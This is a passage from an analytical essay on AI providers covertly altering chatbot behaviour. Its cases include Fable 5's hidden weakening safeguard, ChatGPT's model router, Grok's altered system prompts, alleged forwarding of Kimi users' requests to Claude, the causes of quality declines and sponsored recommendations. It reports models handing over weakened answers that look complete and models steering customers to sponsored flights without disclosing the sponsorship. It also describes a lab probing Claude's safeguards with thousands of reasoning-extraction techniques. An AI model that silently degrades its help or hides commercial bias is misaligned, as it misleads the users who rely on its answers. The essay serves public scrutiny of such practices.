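But testers can count visible errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 programming tasks, one of Fable 5's safeguards handed the work to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials. Fable 5 scored 84.3% and the less restricted Mythos 5 scored 88%, so a tester can reasonably guess where the difference came from. If the same safeguards had silently weakened the answers instead, the tester would have seen a slightly lower score with nothing to explain it.

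Critics learned of the hidden safeguard from Anthropic's own document on the day of release. The case shows that disclosure can lead to a fast correction even when users get no notice, but it offers little evidence about whether anyone would have caught a company that disclosed nothing. Outside testers would have been unlikely to find a safeguard that affected so few requests.

### What developers tell their models about refusing

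Anthropic had already published a rule on this in its constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how the company wants the model to behave. Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it is supposed to be open about declining. The constitution treats handing over a watered-down result while pretending otherwise as a form of dishonesty. Businesses that build products on Claude may narrow what it does, but Claude should still tell their customers what it cannot help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

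The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, had a broader rule. By default, the assistant was not to mislead users, either by stating falsehoods or by deliberately leaving out something that would materially change their understanding. The rule seems to cover a deliberately weakened answer that looks complete.

The original Fable 5 safeguard gave users weakened answers that looked like full attempts, which Claude should not do under its constitution. The programmer gets the same weakened plan and the same false impression of it whether the model or the company is responsible. A defender could argue that the constitution governs only the model's conduct, and the model may not be pretending if a steering vector has made it less capable and it is still doing its best. The published rule arguably strengthens the false impression, because it gives customers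 a reason to assume that an answer without a refusal is a full attempt. Anthropic seems to have eventually accepted that this was a problem, since it told users in its apology that they should "have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why".

### ChatGPT's safety router

OpenAI made a change with a similar structure, though for the benefit of the people affected. On September 2, 2025, a week after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, it announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Its main example was conversations that showed signs of acute distress. OpenAI said its reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently.

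Later that month, subscribers who had chosen the older GPT-4o noticed that some replies seemed to come from a different model. Many were attached to GPT-4o's manner and had protested in August when OpenAI briefly removed it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said that OpenAI was testing the router, which switched models for single messages, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

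OpenAI had disclosed the policy in advance, but users had to ask whether it had affected a particular reply. Few people in the middle of a distressing conversation ask a chatbot which model they are talking to, and those most likely to ask had already noticed something.

The switch may have given a person in danger a more careful answer, but it worked against an adult who was writing a sad short story or wanted GPT-4o's company after a bad day, because they lost the model they had paid to use. A label under each switched reply would have disclosed the switch without stopping it. The label could say "GPT-5 answered this message" without mentioning the user's state of mind, which would address the reasonable worry that someone in distress might take it as a rebuke.

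### Three altered prompts at Grok

The three 2025 incidents with Grok, xAI's chatbot, involved slant, and in two of them staff had apparently acted without approval. In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had recently come from OpenAI and said the company had reversed the change once users pointed it out.

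Of the three, this one best fits the definition of a covert harmful change. Someone who asked Grok who spread misinformation wanted an answer based on the evidence, but the instruction removed part of that evidence because of whom it concerned. The answer might have looked normal. Users caught the change because Grok repeated the instruction when they questioned it.

On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation in the early hours, bypassing its review process. It promised tighter checks and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's prompts. The change was noticeable without a statistical test because the replies were off topic. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, readers might have mistaken its answers for Grok's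 ordinary opinion.

In July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI attributed this to an update to software around the model, which had brought old instructions back into use for about 16 hours. They included an instruction to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, so it picked up extremist views from users. On this account, the incident was largely a bug. But in the days before, xAI had also deliberately instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, so the incident can't be clearly classed as either an accident or a policy. Most of the people Grok insulted also weren't the ones asking it questions, and harm to them falls outside a definition concerned with users.

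These incidents support the premise about providers' ability. By xAI's account, a single employee was able to change what a widely used chatbot told the public, and three months later someone again altered the prompt without approval. The incidents are weak evidence about how often such changes happen, because people only know about the ones that somebody noticed.

### Kimi's customers and Claude's answers

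A provider could also swap the whole model. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 10, 2026), Anthropic alleged that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and most went to its Opus models. It also accused Moonshot of saving some of the exchanges to train its own models.

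Anthropic similarly alleged that DeepSeek's software searched incoming requests for text identifying certain programming tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and passed selected users' requests to Claude. Someone who checked DeepSeek's ordinary chat page would not have encountered the substitution.

If the allegation is true, customers may have received better answers than Kimi would have given, but they were worse off in other ways. One engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company had given Kimi internal code and working login credentials from several firms, and these went to an American company that the engineer had not chosen to deal with. 林 (2026) also points out in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that anyone who judged Kimi by such answers was partly judging Claude. A business might therefore have bought Kimi because of answers that Claude wrote.

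Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, so there is no Moonshot account to compare with Anthropic's. DeepSeek did not answer an inquiry sent outside office hours. On September 22, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that China's internet regulator was investigating both companies. Stan (2026) notes in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that the regulator had questioned staff but not decided on any penalty, and that neither company had commented publicly by then.

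Anthropic's allegation calls for caution because Anthropic competes with both companies and outsiders cannot check the account records behind its attribution. Its report is also not quite consistent about whether the forwarding was covert. It describes Moonshot as silently forwarding requests from users who thought they were using Kimi, but later says that Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot notified its customers. An investigation by a Chinese regulator makes the allegation harder to dismiss as commercial rivalry, though an investigation does not show that the allegation is true.

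Anthropic could make the allegation because the requests arrived on its own servers. Kimi's customers could not see that traffic. If Moonshot had substituted another model of its own, no outside company would have had records of the requests.

### The case for keeping safeguards secret

A good argument for covert safeguards is that telling users when a safeguard has been triggered helps them get around it. An attacker who sees a refusal knows that wording failed and can try others until one gets through. If the safeguard is hidden, the attacker gets an answer every time and has to work out whether it is any good. For a plan to train a large model, that could mean running an expensive experiment.

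This kind of probing does happen. Anthropic's September report describes one lab that sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude's defences stopped the vast majority. The lab then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked.

Secrecy might even harm innocent users less if it allows a narrower filter. Suppose, hypothetically, that out of 10,000 legitimate requests, a visible filter wrongly stops ten and a hidden one wrongly weakens a single answer. If each stopped request wastes five minutes, users of the visible filter lose 50 minutes in total. The hidden filter does less harm only if the one affected user loses less than that, and that user could spend a day acting on the bad answer. The longer loss seems more likely for serious work because the user has no reason to check the answer, but this is an empirical question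 and would vary with the task.

The argument fits Fable 5 poorly. Anthropic already gave visible notice for biology and cybersecurity, where someone who evades a filter could do enormous damage, and for distillation, where it faced organised evaders. If it could tolerate probing in those areas, it needed a special reason not to tolerate it for AI development, and its main stated reason was that a robust filter would have taken longer. Anthropic had also published the policy, on page 13 of the system card. A rival laboratory whose staff read system cards would have known to compare Fable 5's advice with another model's, but a graduate student who had not read that page would have trusted it.

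Hidden weakening also harms users whose answers it doesn't affect. Once users know that a provider does this, anyone who gets a poor answer on a related subject has to wonder whether the model failed or the provider intervened, and they can't find out by asking.

A narrower version of the argument holds. If a provider has good evidence that an account is fraudulent, it may be right to delay telling the account holder while it investigates, as a bank might. But a filter that reacts to a topic, rather than to evidence about the account holder's conduct, will also catch students, academics and ordinary engineers, who have a strong claim to be told at the time. The provider can tell them without revealing what triggered the filter, although even a bare notice gives an attacker some useful information.

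### How the cases compare

| Case | What users could know | Effect on affected users | Deliberate? | Covert harmful change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, original safeguard, June 2026 | Policy disclosed in the system card; no notice with the answer | Weaker help that looked complete | Yes | Yes, despite the disclosure |
| Fable 5, revised safeguard | Notice in apps; a reason returned to developers | Weaker help or a refusal | Yes | No: harmful to some, but announced |
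| ChatGPT's safety router, September 2025 | Policy announced; model named only if the user asked | Possibly safer for people in distress; loss of the chosen model for others | Yes | For some users |
| Grok, February 2025 | Nothing until users found the instruction | Relevant sources left out | Yes, by an employee, according to xAI | Yes |
| Grok, May 2025 | Nothing until xAI explained the odd replies | Irrelevant and slanted answers | Yes, but unauthorised, according to xAI | Yes, though its effects were obvious |
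| Grok, July 2025 | Cause unknown until xAI explained it | Extremist answers; greater harm to third parties | Largely accidental, according to xAI | Yes, mainly as a bug |
| Kimi requests sent to Claude, 2026 | No notice, according to Anthropic, which is unsure what Moonshot told customers | Perhaps better answers; private data exposed | Yes, if the allegation is true | Probably, if the allegation is true |

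## Why falls in quality are hard to recognise

The third premise of the argument from opacity is that outputs alone seldom reveal that a provider has altered a system, or why. This applies even to a general fall in quality, which looks like the weakest case for the premise because it affects many people who have every reason to complain. They do complain, but it is hard to tell which complaints reflect a change in the system, and the companies running these systems have struggled with this too.

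### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

By the summer of 2023, many regular users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release that spring. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove them right. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, all of which OpenAI still offered to developers. In one task, the model had to say whether a number such as 17077 was prime. In the first version of the study, which used 500 numbers, the March version of GPT-4 got almost all of them right and the June version got almost all of them wrong.

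Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" (not prime) would score 0%, though neither would be doing any arithmetic. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In most cases neither version did the divisions. The March version listed a number's possible divisors and then asserted without checking that none of them worked.

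Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy on the mixed set still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, which is about chance. But these composites were easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which excluded numbers with any factor below 30. The revised study drew its composites at random, and about two-thirds of the composites in its range are divisible by 2 or 5. To score 84.0%, the March version must have recognised at least 340 of the 500 composites, or 68%, and checking the last digit could have been enough for most of those. The same two versions can show a collapse, a large fall or hardly any difference, depending on which numbers the tester picks.

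### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor explained the result by distinguishing capability from behaviour. A model's capability is what it can do given a suitable prompt, and its behaviour is what it does with the prompt it gets. Capabilities come mostly from the first, very expensive stage of training. Companies regularly adjust behaviour afterwards with cheaper training, which can bring out a capability or suppress it.

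The prime number results fit this account. When asked to think step by step, GPT-4 gave answers averaging 638 characters in March but about 4 in June, because the newer version just said yes or no. Asking for steps raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% but made almost no difference to the June version's. GPT-3.5 improved between March and June, from 49.6% to 76.2%. The study also reported a decline in programming, but Narayanan and Kapoor found that the newer GPT-4 was adding explanatory text around its code. The original test counted these answers as failures without checking whether the code was correct.

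A failed prompt doesn't show that a model has lost an ability, since a different prompt might bring it back. That doesn't help a business whose software expected plain code and now receives code with commentary. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can affect users in much the same way as a loss of ability. Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general.

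These researchers had data to argue about because OpenAI had kept the March version available to developers, but chatbot users seldom have an old version to test.

### A worse model that users preferred

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, caused it to flatter users, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

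The update had generally done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and relied on the evaluation and A/B test results. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the model's excessive flattery because it measured users' approval, which flattery can increase.

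The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it proactively, but users noticed. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case, first reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours.

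The whole episode took about five days, which is fast compared with the cases that follow. Users could see the flattery in a single reply. A milder tendency to agree with people might have kept getting good ratings for much longer.

### Three faults in Claude's servers

Later that year, three overlapping faults made Claude's answers worse for some users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them in unusual detail.

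The first problem began on August 5, 2025, when Anthropic's routing started sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Because the routing tended to keep people on the same server, some users got a run of poor answers while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

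The second fault came from a configuration error on August 25. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a reply in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters.

The third involved new code for choosing tokens, released at about the same time. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes dropped the most probable one. In the vacuum cleaner example, that would remove brand A, with its 67%, and leave the chatbot to choose between B and C. The fault depended on details such as how many requests a machine was processing together, so the same prompt could fail once and then work.

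Anthropic tested its changes with benchmarks and released them to small groups first, but its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late that month.

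The company rolled back the second fault on September 2 and corrected the routing on September 4, though the correction took until September 16 to reach all of its own platforms and Google's cloud service. It removed the third fault from different models between September 4 and 12. On September 17, six weeks after the first fault appeared, the company marked the matter as resolved in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Even the stray foreign characters, which anyone could see, lasted eight days on Sonnet 4.

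### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations after that incident. Six months later, Claude Code users began to complain again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* eventually identified three changes.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Result | What testing before release had found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort, so that Claude thought for less time | March 4 to April 7 | Weaker answers for people who kept the default | Slightly weaker results and much shorter waits |
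| Deleting old reasoning when a user returned after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had done things | No problem in code reviews or automated tests |
| A system prompt limit of 25 words between actions and, usually, 100 in final replies | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code | No decline in several weeks of tests; a broader set later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation |

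The changes affected different people at different times, which made the overall decline look random. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it couldn't reproduce the problems in its evaluations or through its staff's own use of the tool. Many employees were using a different build from the public one. An unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed its reasoning also hid the deletion bug in most sessions, and finding the cause took more than a week.

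The deletion bug shows how a test can miss a problem that users encounter often. Anthropic considered it unusual for a session to be left idle for an hour, and a benchmark that runs each task straight through would never create such a session. But Willison (2026), who had 11 of them open when he read the explanation, estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. The three changes also did not affect Anthropic's developer service, so outside testers using the same models there would have found nothing wrong.

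The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chip company AMD. On April 2, according to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?*, she published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which suggested that Claude was reasoning less and had begun editing files before reading enough of the surrounding code. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that one update she had discussed only hid the model's thinking and did not reduce it. She was right that the tool had got worse, but not necessarily about every cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that Anthropic's later explanation does not verify everything in her report, but that the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic identified.

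Anthropic published its explanation about seven weeks after the first change. Nolan's *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (2026) says that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. By Anthropic's account, a message inside Claude Code had explained the lower effort setting, so LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) is not quite fair in saying that Anthropic "silently degraded" the tool for the whole period. Most people kept the new default, and some of those who complained may not have connected the message with their results.

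### How many tasks reveal a decline

Suppose a programmer gives a tool tasks that either succeed or fail, and wants to know whether its success rate has dropped. Chance alone will make some weeks better than others. A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and to require an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of a given size. Select Statistics, a consultancy, gives the usual formula for the number of tasks needed in each period:

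$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates before and after the change, and the $z$ values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. For a fall from 80% to 70%, the formula gives $7.84\times(0.16+0.21)/0.01$, or about 290 tasks before the change and 290 after. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, a table from a Cambridge research unit, gives a similar figure, 295. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, smaller declines take far more tasks to detect.

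| Success rate before and after | Tasks needed in each period | Working days at ten tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | about 290 | 29 |
| 80% and 77% | about 2,900 | 290 |
| 80% and 79.36% | about 62,000 | 6,200 |

The last row represents the first weeks of the routing fault at Anthropic, under the pessimistic assumption that the 0.8% of requests that were misrouted all failed completely. A programmer doing ten tasks a day would need more than 20 years of work on each side of the change to detect it. Even the ten-point fall would take 29 working days after the change to detect, whereas the deletion bug in Claude Code lasted 15 days and the word limit lasted four. The same arithmetic applies to the deliberate weakening of a few requests, as in Fable 5.

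Testers can reduce these numbers by giving both versions the same tasks. Tasks that both versions solve, or that neither does, don't help to show which is better, so the test uses only the ones where the result flips. If the versions are equally good, flips in each direction should be about equally common. In Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, the number of tasks needed depends on the flip rate $f$ and the fall in accuracy $\delta$. With the same 5% and 80% standards, it is roughly

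$$n\approx 7.84\times\frac{f}{\delta^2}$$

If one result in ten differs between the two versions, detecting a fall of three percentage points takes about 870 tasks on each version, compared with 2,900. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon could detect a fall as small as 0.3 points in a compressed version of a Llama model by using about 20,000 test questions. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a similar calculation that also allows for asking each question several times.

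A company can compare two versions of a model before release by scoring both on the same tasks, which works well if the tasks resemble what users do. A customer would have had to run and score those tasks before the change, without knowing it was coming. Most people don't repeat the same tasks in their work. A programmer's tasks may become harder as a project grows, and nobody marks each answer right or wrong. One person's sample may also miss a fault that affects only some servers.

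A single task that worked last week and fails today is weak evidence that the model has got worse. Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model and served it with different software and hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the results flipped, with no significant loss of accuracy. They had turned off random sampling, so a chatbot with its normal settings would probably vary more.

### Declines that did not happen

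With enough users, chance will also produce plenty of convincing complaints about a system that has not changed. If 100,000 people each give a tool ten tasks a day and it succeeds 80% of the time, about 3,300 of them will see it fail at least half their tasks on any given day. If even a few of them post about it, readers could easily conclude that something has broken.

People's standards also rise. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and can choose one, call a tie or say that both are bad. All the votes were on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose for all fourteen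 pairs that had plenty of votes both early and late in the period.

In 2024, voters who chose a winner picked the stronger model as often at the end of the year as at the start, so they had not simply become careless. The trend towards harsher votes was only slightly weaker for easy questions in English, at 1.30 points a month, and it also appeared when the researchers compared the same voter's earlier and later votes. However, the researchers could not read the questions, and they identified voters by network address, which several people may share. Exposure to better models seems the most natural explanation for the harsher votes, but the data can't show that it caused them.

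On this evidence, a model's ratings would fall even if its provider never changed it. Of 18 frequently judged models, 17 appeared to be getting significantly worse by this measure. Because nearly all of them shared the trend, it could be estimated from other models' votes and subtracted, which cut the average apparent decline from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A rise in complaints about one product is therefore more informative if complaints about its rivals haven't risen as well.

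The timing of complaints is of limited help in telling whether a model has become worse. Users' standards rise gradually, but faults and disappointment both often start suddenly. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) found that the share of Reddit posts in which users said performance had declined rose by 9.3 percentage points after the release of GPT-5. Posts about disappointed hype rose almost as much. We can't tell from Reddit posts whether a model was weaker or only fell short of what people had been told to expect.

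Users can also experience a real decline in quality that isn't caused by any change the provider made. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports experiments in which models became less accurate within the first 20 turns of a conversation, even when the tasks stayed equally hard. Their replies remained coherent and became more alike, and automatic measures of quality went up as accuracy fell. Someone who always works in one long chat might blame an update for the decline, or might not notice it.

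OpenAI found several of these causes at once when it investigated complaints about Codex, its programming tool. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a dedicated team found no single large fault. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug made the model switch languages in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Part of the decline came from changes in how people used the tool. More of them were having long conversations that Codex had to summarise to make room, and accuracy fell with each summary.

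The team also missed a performance fault that had been in Codex since a release on October 1, 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. An outside developer, johnzfitch, reported the fault on January 8, 2026, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, along with its cause and a way to reproduce it, and a fix followed the next day. It is unclear how much of the earlier dissatisfaction this fault explains. The developer could trace it because OpenAI publishes the code of the Codex program that runs on users' computers. No outsider could have traced a fault in the model or its servers.

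## Paid influence on answers and product rankings

Users can find it harder to notice that payments have influenced a chatbot's recommendations than to notice a fall in quality, because the answers can remain fluent and well informed. Someone who buys the second-best vacuum cleaner on a chatbot's advice may never suspect that a payment influenced it. Advertising also gives the provider a lasting reason to favour somebody other than the user.

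### Four ways to favour a product

Suppose the maker of brand B wants a chatbot to send it more customers. It could buy a labelled advertisement alongside the answer, so that the chatbot recommends brand A and a box underneath, marked "Sponsored", shows brand B. It could pay for an advertisement within the answer, where the chatbot works a sentence or two about brand B into its own advice, with or without a label. Or it could pay for ranking, where the chatbot adds no text but names brand B first more often, because its maker has paid or because the provider earns a commission. In a fourth case, self-preference, the provider favours its own products without any outside payment, for instance by having the chatbot send programmers to the provider's coding tool.

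A customer can ignore a box marked "Sponsored", but paid ranking and self-preference are harder to correct for because there is no separate text to label. Either one is a covert harmful change if the provider does not disclose it and it leads to a worse recommendation for the customer.

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

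$$P(x\mid do(\pi),u,c)-P(x\mid do(\varnothing),u,c)$$

Here $x$ is a product, $u$ the user's preferences and $c$ the conversation. The first term is the chance that the system recommends the product with a commercial arrangement $\pi$ in place, and the second is the chance without it. If a payment raised brand B's share of recommendations from 24% to 35%, its influence would be 11 percentage points. Outsiders can estimate only the first term directly, because they can't query a copy of the system that never had the arrangement.

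The definition also covers sellers who rewrite their web pages, without the provider's help, to make chatbots favour them. The customer sees the same shift towards brand B whoever caused it.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced on January 16, 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) noted that Google had insisted two days earlier that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. The test started in the United States on February 9 for signed-in adults on the Free plan or the paid Go plan, and ads appeared below the answer. The Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* places this format at the "obvious" end of a range that extends to hidden commercial content.

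At launch, OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers and that advertisers would receive only totals, such as views and clicks, not chats. It said that during the test it would not show ads to people it knew or predicted to be under 18, or near topics such as health, mental health and politics. OpenAI matched ads to the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads, and said it would show the most relevant ad first if several advertisers were a match.

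By May, according to Qiu and Mei, advertisers could pay per thousand views or per click, through a second-price auction weighted by relevance. In a typical auction of this kind, software multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose brand A bids $2.00 a click with a relevance score of 0.5, and brand B bids $1.50 with a score of 0.8. Brand B wins by 1.20 to 1.00 and pays $1.25 a click (1.00 ÷ 0.8). Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model interprets the user's intent across several messages before the auction runs. A change to that model could alter who wins even if no advertiser changed a bid.

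OpenAI soon introduced more ad formats. Its *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published on September 16, announced a test of Sponsored Agents, business-sponsored chatbots that open when a user clicks an ad. On October 5, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also confirmed a test of ads shown during ChatGPT's processing time. By October 21, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

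OpenAI now describes its limits on ad placement in broader terms. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a summary of the October 5 announcement, mentions guardrails that assess whether a conversation is suitable for ads and help keep them out of emotionally vulnerable or sensitive conversations. These guardrails could protect more or fewer people than a list of topics would, depending on how well the assessment works.

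OpenAI has maintained its promise of separation throughout, and none of the new formats breaks it. But a Sponsored Agent complicates the boundary, because once the user clicks, the replies come from an agent that a business is paying for.

### What other providers do

Google has shown ads with AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, on desktop computers since May 2025. The ads come from advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns and can appear above or below the summary or, in some countries, within it. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) describes a November count of ads in AI Overviews, Google's AI Mode and ChatGPT. Microsoft puts ads below Copilot's answers and introduces them with a line explaining how they relate to the conversation. Perplexity, an AI search company, sells products through its service but says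 advertisers cannot pay to appear in its listings.

Anthropic has pledged that Claude will carry no ads. According to Qiu and Mei's summary, users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations, advertisers will not influence Claude's responses, and Claude will not include unsolicited placements for third parties' products. Anyone can check for sponsored links by looking at the screen. The promise about advertisers' influence is as hard to check as OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence its answers, though Anthropic has less reason to break it while it has no advertisers. The promise about product placements covers other companies' products, so it does not rule out Claude favouring Anthropic's own.

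Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented commercial system, as of May 2026, that auctioned places inside generated text. Academics have designed several. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, describe one in which advertisers bid to influence the probabilities from which the model draws each token. In a simple version of the idea, the final probability of token $i$ would be

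$$P(i)=(1-w)\,P_0(i)+w\,P_{\text{ad}}(i)$$

where $P_0$ comes from the ordinary model, $P_{\text{ad}}$ comes from a model that favours the advertiser, and $w$ grows with the bid. If the ordinary model gives brand B 24%, the advertiser's model gives it 90% and $w$ is one-sixth, the result is 35%. Every answer is then partly an advertisement, but no sentence in it is *the* advertisement.

### Whether people notice ads inside answers

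Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and wrote ads into its answers (*GenAI Advertising*, 2024, later published as *Ads That Talk Back*). The software assigned each conversation to one of 576 topics and inferred the user's interests, demographics and personality from the chat. It then picked one of that topic's ten products at random, to imitate an auction, and prompted the model to work it into the reply. The researchers compared 179 participants who used a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or ads with an on-screen disclosure.

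Even with the disclosure, 49% of participants noticed no ads. Participants often noticed a product without thinking of it as advertising, and very few clicked on the disclosure. They rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads. When they learned that the answers contained ads, they found the practice manipulative and intrusive. Some tried to find out more by asking the chatbot, which is unreliable, as AdExchanger's reporter discovered.

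The higher ratings matter because companies use ratings to decide what to release. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update did well with the users who tried it, and an unlabelled ad might do well in an A/B test for a similar reason. Ordinary quality tests would also be little help, because writing ads into answers lowered the models' scores by only about 2% on some benchmarks, and a programmer would need thousands of tasks to detect a fall that small.

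The experiment was online and used a purpose-built chatbot and fairly old models. People who have since seen ads in ChatGPT may be more alert to advertising, but they may also have learned to look for ads in a box and trust everything outside it.

Labels also affect where in an answer people prefer ads to appear. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared versions of the same answer with the same ad at the front, early on, late or at the end. Across 18,576 judgments, people tended to prefer placements that made the ad less noticeable, and adding a "Sponsored" label shifted their preference towards the end. OpenAI's original placement therefore suits users' preferences if the ads are labelled. Without labels, a provider would have less reason to keep ads out of the middle of answers.

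### Models told to favour a sponsor

A provider might not need an elaborate auction to sell rankings. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. A system prompt encouraged the model to favour certain airlines but did not require it to. The model then had to choose between a cheaper flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and customer type, and chose the sponsoring airlines at random so that a model's existing preference for an airline would not distort the results.

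Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers whose messages suggested they were well off and 49% of those who seemed poorer. Rewording the sponsorship instruction made no significant difference.

In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the customer and the reasoning setting. The researchers detected no false statements about price, duration or stops, so a customer who checked those details would have found them accurate. But when a model mentioned the sponsored flight, it did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time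 on average, and it left out the price 21% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus hardly ever praised the sponsored flight above the one the customer had asked for, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

The experiment shows that a provider might be able to shift a chatbot's recommendations covertly with a few words in a system prompt, without retraining the model or instructing it to lie. The models were tested under experimental instructions, so the results don't show that any company gives its chatbot such a prompt. One could also object that models are supposed to follow their operators' reasonable wishes.

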